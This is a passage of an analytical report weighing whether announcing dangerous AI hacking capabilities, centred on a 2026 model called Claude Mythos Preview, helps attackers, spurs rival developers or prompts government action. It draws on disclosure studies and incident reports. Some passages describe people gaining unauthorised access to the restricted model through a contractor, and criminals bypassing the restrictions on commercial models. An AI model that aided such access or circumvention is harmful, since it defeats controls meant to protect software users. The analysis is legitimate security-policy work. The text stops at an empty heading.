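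The suspicion is reasonable when the claim is vague, because a company can make a vague claim just as easily whether or not it is true. Suppose, using invented figures, that one new model in five is dangerous. Companies with a dangerous model announce it 90% of the time, and companies with an ordinary model make the same announcement 60% of the time because they want the attention. Someone who hears the announcement should raise their estimate that the model is dangerous from 20% to only about 27%, which is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48). If both kinds of company made the announcement equally often, people would learn nothing from it about whether the model is dangerous.

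Now suppose an independent body gives the model a test that 80% of dangerous models pass but only 5% of ordinary ones do. If the model passes, the estimated probability that it is dangerous rises from 27% to about 86%. The test result is much stronger evidence than the announcement because an ordinary model would probably have failed.

Holding a model back is itself some evidence, since the company gives up sales. It is weaker evidence if the company can still supply its largest customers or couldn't have served many more people anyway.

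The AI Security Institute's tests are the best reply to the charge against Anthropic, because the institute has no model to sell and the tests covered the right thing. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In a follow-up on 22 May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they had been most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one.

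AISI was calmer than Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues called the model a "watershed moment for security", while AISI called it a step up at a time when AI hacking was already improving rapidly, and found only "continued improvement" on short hacking puzzles. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, AISI also found that the model couldn't reliably attack hardened networks by itself. These results refute the charge that Anthropic invented the danger, but it is harder to dismiss the milder charge that Anthropic described a real advance in the most dramatic terms available.

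AISI's simulated attacks also don't test Anthropic's most striking claim, that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in real software. Carlini and colleagues admit that withholding the details makes some of their claims hard to verify. As evidence, they report that hired experts checked 198 of the model's bug reports. The experts' severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. From this, they estimate that the remaining reports include over a thousand critical flaws.

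This is useful evidence, but Anthropic paid the experts and chose what they saw. Its process sends the most severe reports to human reviewers first, so the 198 that were checked may not resemble the thousands that were not. The flaws that maintainers have fixed are better evidence, because the maintainers had no reason to help Anthropic advertise, but in April 2026 these flaws made up less than 1% of the total.

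Anthropic gave outsiders a way to check more of the claim later. It promised to replace each published hash with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. For flaws it had reported by the day of the announcement, that deadline fell on 20 August 2026. For the rest, the 135 days start only when Anthropic sends the report, and many of those flaws were still awaiting human review.

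## Whether announcements help attackers

Supporters of secrecy, openness and tiered disclosure disagree first about whether announcing a dangerous capability causes more attacks than it prevents. If it does, there is a strong case for confidentiality, but if it prevents more, there is little reason to wait. Developers have made such announcements only a few times, so most of the evidence comes from older subjects, mainly software flaws and terrorism.

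### When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

Computer security experts often say "there is no security through obscurity", while a Second World War slogan was "loose lips sink ships". In 2004 the legal scholar Peter Swire proposed a model to explain when each is right. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the model sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers, by pointing out something they would have missed, and how much they help defenders, by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them.

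| | Helps defenders a little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Swire thought secrecy worked best against an attacker's first attempt. Hiding defences helps an army facing a single attack much more than it helps a software company, because hackers can easily attack the same program thousands of times and learn from each failure. By the same reasoning, silence about an AI model is most useful while the developer restricts access to it.

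He concluded that disclosure favours defenders when there are many of them, when no channel reaches them without also reaching attackers, and when nobody can order them to adopt a fix. These conditions fit hacking fairly well. Biology is closer to the military case, because officials can warn most of the defenders privately.

No one can use the model to decide whether to publish a particular finding, because its variables are only ever high or low, rather than numbers. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called it "semi-mathematical" for this reason.

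After OpenAI held back GPT-2, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) applied similar reasoning to AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. In their framework, how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use an idea but not to discover it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the danger, how many more people would work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

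They reject the common excuse that somebody else will publish soon anyway. If every researcher relied on it, everything would be published, so they think each researcher should decide what policy they would want the whole field to follow.

Shevlane and Dafoe gave three reasons why AI might be worse than software in this respect:

- Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the patch out automatically, but much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People can't easily stop trusting familiar voices, and would lose something useful if they did.
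- Tools that detect AI-generated material may not help much, because attackers can train their systems to evade them.
- The defenders are often large technology companies with their own AI researchers, who would probably have made the discovery themselves.

They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

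Their argument applies less well to a model like Claude Mythos Preview, because maintainers can patch the flaws it finds, even though nobody can patch its ability to hack. The argument is stronger for biology, where, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. They were also writing about research papers, code and trained models, which give attackers far more than an announcement does. Someone who reads that a model can hack still needs such a model, and as long as none is available, hardly anyone is in the Goldilocks zone.

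### A break-even calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an announcement reaches 10,000 people who would like to do harm. If it leads one in 1,000 of them, or 10 people, to try an attack, and 2% of those succeed, it causes an average of 0.2 extra attacks a year. If there would otherwise have been 3 attacks a year, and defenders who respond to the announcement prevent 10% of them, it prevents 0.3. The announcement then prevents slightly more attacks than it causes.

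In general, an announcement does net harm when

people reached × share who try × share who succeed > baseline attacks × share prevented.

With the other figures unchanged, the balance turns when the success rate exceeds 3%. Small changes elsewhere can also reverse the result.

| Assumption | Extra attacks a year | Attacks prevented a year | Effect of announcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 fewer |
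| 3% of attempts succeed | 0.3 | 0.3 | None |
| 1 in 500 tries instead of 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 more |
| Private warnings alone would have prevented 7% of attacks | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.11 more |

The last row matters most to the dispute about confidentiality. Supporters of confidential channels would still warn some people privately, so an announcement should get credit only for the attacks it prevents beyond those that private warnings would have prevented. In this example, that is 3% of the baseline instead of 10%.

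The most uncertain figure is the share of people who try an attack because of the announcement. Testers can estimate how often an attempt would succeed, and records of past attacks exist, at least for hacking. But attackers rarely explain what gave them the idea, and some of those who act after an announcement would have acted anyway. Nobody has a good basis for choosing among 1 in 500, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

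The calculation also treats all attacks as equally harmful. An amateur who acts on a headline may do less damage than a professional group that better defences would have stopped. If so, the case for announcing is stronger than the table suggests.

Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, studied a similar choice for governments that hold information useful to terrorists. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, they found that the result depended on how likely the terrorists were to have the information already, and on whether the government could use openness to find and fix weaknesses. These factors affect the left and right sides of the inequality, respectively.

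### Attacks after someone publishes a software flaw

The best measurements concern individual software flaws. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, used data from 11 million computers running Symantec security software. They started with flaws already made public, identified malicious files that exploited them, and then searched old download records to see when those files first appeared. This let them find attacks that nobody had noticed at the time.

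Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws became public. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and 15 of the 18 hit fewer than 1,000 of the computers in the data. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000-fold. Bilge and Dumitras thought the most likely explanation was that other criminals had copied exploits known to work.

This number, often the most alarming in the debate, is a maximum, not an average. It also comes from flaws for which somebody had already built a working attack, so other criminals had something to copy. There was no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret, so some of the increase might have happened without disclosure.

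Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, did have a comparison group. They searched the records of 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so attacks on them are relatively easy to recognise. The search covered attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They compared changes in attacks on flaws that were public but unpatched with changes in attacks on flaws that were still secret. By this measure, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks a day.

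That figure is less reliable than it looks, because only 44 of the flaws attracted any attacks and the table behind the average seems to contain a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the table lists this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign reduces the average effect to about 0.25 attacks a day. The paper gives a standard error of 0.33, so an effect that small could easily be due to chance.

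Arora and colleagues also ran a regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws. In that analysis, publication added about 0.11 attacks per computer per day, which is again small compared with the uncertainty in the underlying estimates. Their results are only weak evidence that disclosure increases attacks.

They also found that attackers took an average of 40 days to attack a flaw published without a patch, but 16 days when a patch came out with it. They thought the patch itself gave attackers useful information. A patch changes the faulty part of the program, which helps anyone who studies it work out what was wrong.

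*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that attacks started earlier and spread to more targets after full disclosure of a flaw than after limited disclosure, but that their total volume was about the same. The difference was larger when people were reporting many flaws at once, possibly because attackers took advantage of overstretched defenders. If that is right, a model that finds thousands of flaws could make careless disclosure more harmful.

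All three studies concern specific flaws. An attacker can learn from a published flaw which program is weak and often how to exploit it, while announcing a capability might identify no target. The 100,000-fold increase is therefore not an estimate of what happens when a company reveals that its model can hack. The studies do show that criminals watch what defenders publish and that more detail brings attacks sooner. They support withholding details more strongly than they support hiding that a capability exists.

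### Al-Qaeda and biological weapons

In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote to its military chief that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easy they were to make. A journalist found the message on a computer he bought in Kabul after the American invasion. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point.

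Al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television to show how little of a biological agent could kill half the people in Washington. A photograph of him with the bag was allegedly found in Afghanistan as well.

Lewis and colleagues used this history to argue that talking about a threat can create it. The message supports their argument, but there are other possible explanations for al-Qaeda's interest. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, thought the group became interested after the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Osama bin Laden had also declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. The warnings may therefore have influenced which weapon al-Qaeda chose without creating its desire for one.

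The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, who failed to get the materials he needed and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree, worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion in October 2001 forced the group to abandon it. Malaysian police arrested him that December, and the programme never produced a usable weapon.

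In terms of the break-even calculation, the warnings seem to have increased the share who tried, but nobody succeeded. The warnings that impressed al-Zawahiri also exaggerated how easy the work was, and may have led al-Qaeda to spend two years on a project that was beyond it. But a better-funded group might have got further, so this is a poor reason to exaggerate warnings.

Historians also know about this case only by luck, because somebody sold a stolen computer containing the message to a reporter. If other groups heard the same warnings and ignored them, they probably left no memo about it. One confirmed example is enough to show that an attention hazard can be real, but not to estimate how often developers should expect one.

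### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

The announcement of Mythos Preview is a more direct test. On 21 April, Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since. According to The Next Web, they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

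Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Fortune (2026) reported that the group involved still had access two weeks after the announcement, but hadn't used it for cyberattacks.

The group didn't need the announcement to become interested, even though the timing suggests a link. Its members met on a Discord channel devoted to finding out about unreleased AI models. They also had help that few readers of the news could have had. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was hosted from what it knew of Anthropic's past practices. Some of that information had leaked from Mercor, an AI training company.

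Access was expanding at the same time. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that it was giving the model to more than 40 companies and institutions (Tech Brew, 2026). Each one, along with its suppliers, was another possible route to the model. The announcement might have prompted the group to look, or the wider access might have made its search succeed. The published accounts are compatible with either explanation, or both.

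The incident weakens the assumption behind restricted release that only approved people will have the model. If hobbyists who collected unreleased models could get access within a day, a foreign intelligence service might have done so too. But this is mainly a security problem, because the group could have accessed an unannounced model with the same protections just as easily once its members learned that it existed.

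### Criminals' interest after April 2026

Criminals noticed the announcement. The security company Sophos monitors underground forums, and its *AI in the underground* describes how established members discussed Mythos Preview after 7 April. Some doubted Anthropic's claims, while many speculated about what AI could do for them. Sophos gives no count of these posts and doesn't connect any of them to an attack.

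It also describes a trend that began before the announcement. Since the start of 2026, more forum members had been offering to hire or work with people who could use AI for them. Sophos picked out four dated posts about AI-assisted tools or services, two from before the announcement and two from after. Four posts are too few to establish a trend, but they don't suggest a sudden change in April.

Academic research on cybercrime forums provides clearer evidence about the months before. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) reports that criminals began using Claude for coding on a large scale in January 2026, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. Forum users generally had low skills and did not discuss advanced new methods to any notable extent. Talk of new kinds of crime was mostly speculation based on cybersecurity news.

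That last finding gives some support to both sides. Criminals evidently follow the news, so an announcement can reach them. But most of those on the forums seem to lack the skill to do much with what they read unless a model does nearly everything for them. Their lack of skill protects defenders less as such models improve.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, reported that attackers had moved since February from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. According to a Fortune extract in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google had disrupted hackers who used an AI model to find and exploit an unknown software flaw and were planning to exploit it on a large scale. Google didn't think they had used its own model, Gemini.

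The security company Flashpoint reported that in the first half of 2026 criminals were building their own AI models without safeguards, or bypassing the restrictions on commercial ones. Companies that sell protection benefit when customers worry about attackers, so their descriptions warrant some caution, especially when they don't include numbers.

None of these reports separates the weeks before 7 April from the weeks after. Google's covers February to May, and Flashpoint's covers January to June. Attackers' use of AI grew during both periods, but models also improved, prices changed and criminals learned from one another. No known count compares attempts to misuse AI before and after this announcement or any other. The available evidence therefore doesn't show whether announcing Mythos Preview caused attacks.

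### Announcing a capability and giving access to it

The "release" of Mythos Preview is often discussed as one event, but Anthropic both told the public what the model could do and let selected organisations use it. Telling attackers about a model gives them an idea, while giving access helps defenders directly and also helps attackers if access spreads too far.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) comes closest to providing before-and-after data, but its data are mostly about the effect of access to the model. Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, compared 13 large American organisations that received the model early through Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed relative to the excluded firms, and they fixed reported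 flaws as quickly as before.

Mosk found no sign that the additional disclosures helped attackers. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the American firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws didn't change.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall even when nobody has prevented an attack. If a company discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share halves. The largest drop was in flaws that attackers were already using when the flaws became public, so Mosk thinks defenders were finding flaws before attackers could. He may be right, but an unchanged number of exploited flaws is better evidence that the disclosures did no harm than that they prevented attacks.

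The study can't show whether the announcement encouraged attackers in general, because criminals who attack Chinese software could read the same news as those who attack American software. If the announcement made both groups more active, attacks on both sets of firms would rise together, and Mosk's comparison would cancel out the increase.

In Mosk's data, disclosures by the Glasswing firms nearly doubled in March 2026, when the launch partners already had the model but Anthropic hadn't yet announced it. Chinese firms could read the announcement in April but couldn't use the model, and their disclosures showed no comparable rise. This suggests that defenders found more flaws because they had access, and that news of the model alone helped them little. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules. The announcement may also have persuaded organisations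 to install patches faster, which Mosk couldn't observe.

If that reading is right, it weakens the case for announcements as a defense against hacking, since Anthropic could have given the same firms access without telling anyone else. It does not affect the argument from accountability.

A study that separated the effect of announcing a model's capabilities from the effect of access to the model would need announcements made well before outsiders could use it. OpenAI came close to providing one in 2026, when it warned about GPT-6 Astra on 7 August, almost four weeks before it began releasing the model on 3 September.

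Researchers could count how often people asked models already on sale for help with hacking before and after 7 August, and compare this with requests for help with something the warning didn't mention, such as romance fraud. If only the hacking requests rose, that would suggest the announcement caused the increase. A further rise after 3 September in hacking requests to Astra itself would suggest that the cause was access to the model.

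One such comparison wouldn't be enough. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face less than three weeks before its warning, so people were already talking about AI and hacking. Developers could randomize the date of each announcement within a window of a few weeks and pool the results from several findings. Over many announcements, the effects of other news would tend to average out. The delay would have to be short enough not to leave defenders exposed.

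The researchers would also need to count attempts instead of successful attacks, because attempts are far more common. In the break-even example, defenders reduce successful attacks from 3 a year to 2.7. If attacks occur independently, researchers would need about 500 years of records before the change and another 500 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction at the usual 5% significance level. But curious readers, students and journalists also ask about hacking after a big announcement, so reviewers would have to judge which requests were serious attempts without knowing when people had sent them.

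Only the developers have these records, and several would have to share them, because a criminal blocked by one company can try another. Criminals who run models on their own computers leave no records with any developer. Researchers would need decoy computers, like the ones Arora and colleagues used twenty years ago, to catch some of their attacks.

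## Whether announcements spur rival developers

Rival developers also read announcements, and unlike most criminals they have the staff and computers to build an equivalent model. If an announcement leads a rival to build one sooner, and the rival then lets anyone download it, attackers also get the capability sooner. How much this matters depends on how much a rival gains from knowing only that something works.

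### What rivals learn without the method

A company considering an expensive research project has to allow for failure. Suppose, using invented figures, that building a model that can hack unaided would cost $50 million and that success would be worth $150 million. The project is worth trying only if the chance of success is above one in three. A company that puts the chance at 25% would expect to lose $12.5 million on average. If a competitor then shows that it can be done, and the company raises its estimate to 80%, it would expect to gain $70 million on average.

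A company choosing among ten possible projects also learns from an announcement which one has worked for another developer. The announcement puts pressure on the company too, because customers, investors and officials start asking why it has nothing similar.

Rivals can't learn how to build the model from any of this, although the line between announcing a capability and explaining how to achieve it isn't perfectly sharp. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general improvements, so rivals learned that they didn't need to look for a special technique, but they still had to build an equally strong model.

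An announcement changes little for a company that already expected to succeed. In the example, a company that put its chance of success at 70% would have gone ahead anyway. OpenAI was probably in this position by February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that it rated "High" for hacking and had directly trained to find software flaws.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Other groups built similar models within months. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model the same size as the full GPT-2. OpenAI released the full version in November.

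Factors other than the announcement may explain the apparent race to copy GPT-2. OpenAI had also published a paper describing the model and released smaller versions of it, which gave rivals much of the method. GPT-2 was an enlarged version of an earlier model, so someone might well have built an equivalent without hearing about it. OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model also gave people a reason to copy it, since nobody needs to recreate a model they can download.

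### OpenAI after Mythos Preview

On 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its existing GPT-5.4 with extra training and fewer restrictions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described it as "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos". OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) doesn't mention Mythos, and presents the model as preparation for stronger ones due in the next few months. OpenAI had started the access programme in February, but extra training of this kind can be quick, so it could have planned the release for months or hurried it out after Anthropic's announcement.

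GPT-5.5 followed about nine days later. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that recent tests suggested it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.5 also matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's 32-step simulated attack.

OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to the announcement, because the model came out 16 days later. The initial stage of training a large model typically takes three to six months, according to Palyekar's *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports*, a Reuters summary of a Financial Times article. The two companies must therefore have reached similar abilities in parallel. The announcement could still have led OpenAI to release the model sooner or advertise its hacking skill more heavily.

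OpenAI's terms of access look more like a response to Anthropic's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the roughly 40 organisations that had Mythos Preview with OpenAI's plan for much wider access. OpenAI wrote that it wasn't practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads like a criticism of Anthropic's approach. If it was, Anthropic's announcement may have affected who could use a strong hacking model, even though it didn't lead to a new one.

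### Chinese companies and regulators

Two days after the announcement, Tencent's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) summarised Anthropic's claims and then presented the Chinese company's automated system for finding flaws. The system was already working, so the announcement gave Tencent an occasion to promote it.

The Chinese security firm 360 had also started earlier. According to Insurance Journal (2026), 360 had claimed in recent months that its AI agent had found close to 1,000 unknown flaws. Some of this may be exaggerated. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with one of the flaws that 360 claimed. Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich, who analysed the claims, thought the system fell short of what Anthropic had described.

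On 24 June, 360 unveiled two more tools and presented them as a homegrown rival to Mythos. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, said such a powerful weapon "cannot be held only by others" (Quartz, 2026). According to The Decoder, he put the gap between the best Chinese and Western models at 20 to 30% and said China couldn't wait for its models to catch up before looking for flaws. Zhou openly named the American model as a reason to act, but he was also selling security tools, and a comparison with a famous competitor is good advertising.

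Other Chinese developers treated Mythos as a target. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June Jie Tang, a co-founder of the AI company Z.ai, told Elon Musk that China would have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of the year. In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, the numerical settings a model learns from data. Industry estimates put Anthropic's later Mythos 5 at about 8 trillion. Reuters couldn't verify the Financial Times report.

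Of the large projects, ByteDance's model is the most likely to have been started with knowledge of Mythos. Training was at an early stage in August, according to Finance.ua's *ByteDance разрабатывает одну из самых больших ИИ-моделей в мире*, a Russian-language account of the same report, so it probably began after April. But ByteDance had been investing heavily in data centres and AI researchers for three years, and neither account links its decision to build the model to Anthropic's announcement.

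Chinese firms also had a reason to act that had little to do with feasibility. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates a warning from analysts at the consulting firm IDC that companies in Project Glasswing could use the model to find and fix their flaws, while Chinese companies had to rely on their own efforts. Being excluded from the model's benefits may have worried Chinese firms more than learning that it existed.

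Rivals may copy a competitor's caution as well as its capabilities. Z.ai delayed its GLM-5.3 model by two weeks for more safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report from 7 July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. The announcement may have contributed to the delay or to the limits under consideration, but there is no direct evidence of this.

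### The leak in March

Rivals could have known about Mythos 12 days before Anthropic announced it. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left a draft blog post in a publicly searchable store of files. According to the draft, the company had finished training the model, which was "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The draft also described a new tier of models larger than Opus and a plan to give defenders early access. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a model with meaningful advances in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity.

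The leaked draft gave rivals the main fact and a hint about size, but no method. The April announcement mostly added evidence, so measuring rivals' responses only from 7 April starts too late. GPT-5.4-Cyber came out a week after the announcement but 19 days after the leak, which gave OpenAI more time to prepare a response. GPT-5.5 came out 28 days after the leak, still much too soon for OpenAI to have trained it from scratch in response.

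The leak also shows how easily secrecy can fail. Anthropic's staff had been using the model for only 30 days when it happened. Nobody had to steal the files, because the company's publishing software made uploads public unless someone changed a setting.

Days later Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). A Chinese article translated by ChinaTalk put the leak at over 500,000 lines and cited a security researcher who thought it would help adversaries catch up sooner. Competitors could study the code to see how Anthropic had built a working product, though it didn't contain the model itself. If a Chinese coding agent improved later that spring, the leaked code might have helped it more than the news about Mythos did.

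### How much delay silence could buy

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are the most worrying kind of imitation because their developers can't withdraw them or monitor how people use them. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as a closed model from February 2026, and on long simulated attacks it did about as well as one from November 2025.

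Developers had announced and released those closed models, so the measured lag already includes any help that rivals got from the news. Silence would have lengthened the lag only if the news had made rivals work faster. If it made them 20% faster, the work they did in 7 months would otherwise have taken 8.4 months. Nobody knows the true speed-up, so the percentages in the table are illustrations.

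| How much faster rivals work after the news | What silence adds to a 4-month lag | What silence adds to a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 months | 0.7 months |
| 20% | 0.8 months | 1.4 months |
| 50% | 2 months | 3.5 months |
| 100% | 4 months | 7 months |

So unless announcements speed rivals up a great deal, silence delays them by weeks rather than years. The delay may be even shorter, because once a closed model is on sale, rivals could train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. To get the full delay, a developer would have to keep the model off the market as well as keep quiet about it.

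A Chinese article in ChinaTalk's collection argues that withholding the best models would make it much harder for trailing companies to distil them or find out how they work. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale while, in the words of another Chinese commentator, "telling you exactly how strong that model is". Rivals therefore know what level of capability to aim for, but they get much less help in reaching it than if the model were on general sale.

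The delay also has a downside for defenders. With a 7-month lag and a 20% speed-up, defenders whom the developer warns privately get 8.4 months to prepare instead of 7, but everyone else loses the 7 months of warning they would have had. That is a bad tradeoff for defending against hacking, but it might be a good one in biology, where private warnings can reach most defenders.

AISI cautioned that its estimate didn't predict when open-weight models would match the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that open-source or Chinese developers would take 6 to 12 months to match Mythos. GLM-5.3, released in August, did so sooner on at least one test. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that it produced complete attacks on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of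 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, ran the comparison in which GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at writing attacks on one program. The US standards agency NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed leading American models by about four months. But GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios in tests by the security firm Irregular, so its result on one program doesn't mean it matches Mythos Preview at everything.

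### What silence can reveal

Stopping publication can also alert rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had helped discover a form of nuclear fission two years earlier, looked through foreign journals for responses to his work and found that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet programme.

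The Soviet government approved a modest programme that September. Flyorov's letter may not have been decisive, because Soviet spies had been sending reports on British bomb research since 1941.

Flyorov could draw his conclusion because the physicists had published freely before they stopped. An AI company that normally publishes hacking scores with every model would raise the same suspicion if it left them out once. Withholding the scores for every model, dangerous or not, would reveal less, but the public would also lose the harmless results.

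Defenders' behaviour can also alert rivals to a new capability. Mosk found a jump in the Glasswing companies' disclosures in March, and a rival who noticed it might have guessed that the companies had a new tool.

### Telling the causes apart

General progress explains GPT-5.5 better than the announcement or the leak does. It also partly explains why open-weight models now lag closed ones by less. One of the two models behind AISI's estimate of that lag, DeepSeek V4-Pro, came out about five months after the closed model it matched on short tasks, or around April. Its developers must have done most of the work before they could have heard of Mythos.

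It is harder to tell whether the announcement spurred GLM-5.3. Z.ai had about four months between the announcement and the release, enough time to change its priorities. But it was already improving its models quickly, and by then it could also have learned from American models on general sale. The leak and the announcement were only 12 days apart, so there is no practical way to separate their effects on a project lasting months.

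Researchers could measure how far the same Chinese models trail in hacking and in a skill where nobody had announced a breakthrough, such as translation. If the hacking gap shrank much faster after April while the translation gap kept to its earlier trend, Mythos probably influenced what Chinese developers worked on. The comparison would be imperfect, because companies have strong commercial reasons to improve at programming, and a model that programs better usually hacks better too. Internal budgets and the dates when companies approved each training run would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish either.

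## What public announcements and confidential notices have led to

Public announcements and confidential notices of dangerous AI capabilities are both meant to prompt action. Supporters of announcements expect public pressure to get results, while supporters of confidentiality expect a few informed officials to get them sooner. The United States tried both in 2026, which gives some evidence of what each achieved and whether outsiders could check the results.

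### From the Mythos announcement to an executive order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its early-access programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. Briefings for central banks and finance ministers followed, and on 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity. The timing alone does not establish that the announcement led to the briefings or the executive order.

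Project Glasswing can't be an effect of the announcement, because its launch partners had already been using the model for weeks. The briefings are a more plausible effect, since the announcement gave financial officials a reason to ask whether their banks' software was safe. But Anthropic or the US government could have briefed them privately, and confidential channels exist to reach specialist audiences like finance ministries. The announcement probably mattered most to officials in countries that an American channel would have left out.

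The order came exactly eight weeks after the announcement. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, describes fears in Washington and on Wall Street about the hacking skills of Anthropic's models. A Wall Street Journal story, syndicated in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, went further, reporting that models like Mythos had thrown the administration's hands-off AI strategy into disarray. Both accounts point to what the models could do rather than to the announcement. Anthropic was already talking to US officials before 7 April, so they would have known about the model without the announcement.

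Some evidence suggests that publicity helped. NIST, the federal standards agency, had agreements that let it examine new Anthropic and OpenAI models before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Trump administration inherited that private access in January 2025 but didn't order a classified review of models until after Mythos. However, no earlier model had been as good at hacking, so officials may have been reacting to Mythos's abilities rather than to the publicity.

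Publicity didn't determine what the order said. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* describes an earlier draft that would have let the government study new models for 90 days before public release. Trump postponed the signing a few hours beforehand "because I didn't like certain aspects of it", and worried that the order could hurt American companies competing with China. The version he signed allows up to 30 days. The cut may be smaller than it looks, because the 90 days would have run until the model's public release, while the 30 days run only until other approved organisations get it.

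### What the order sets up

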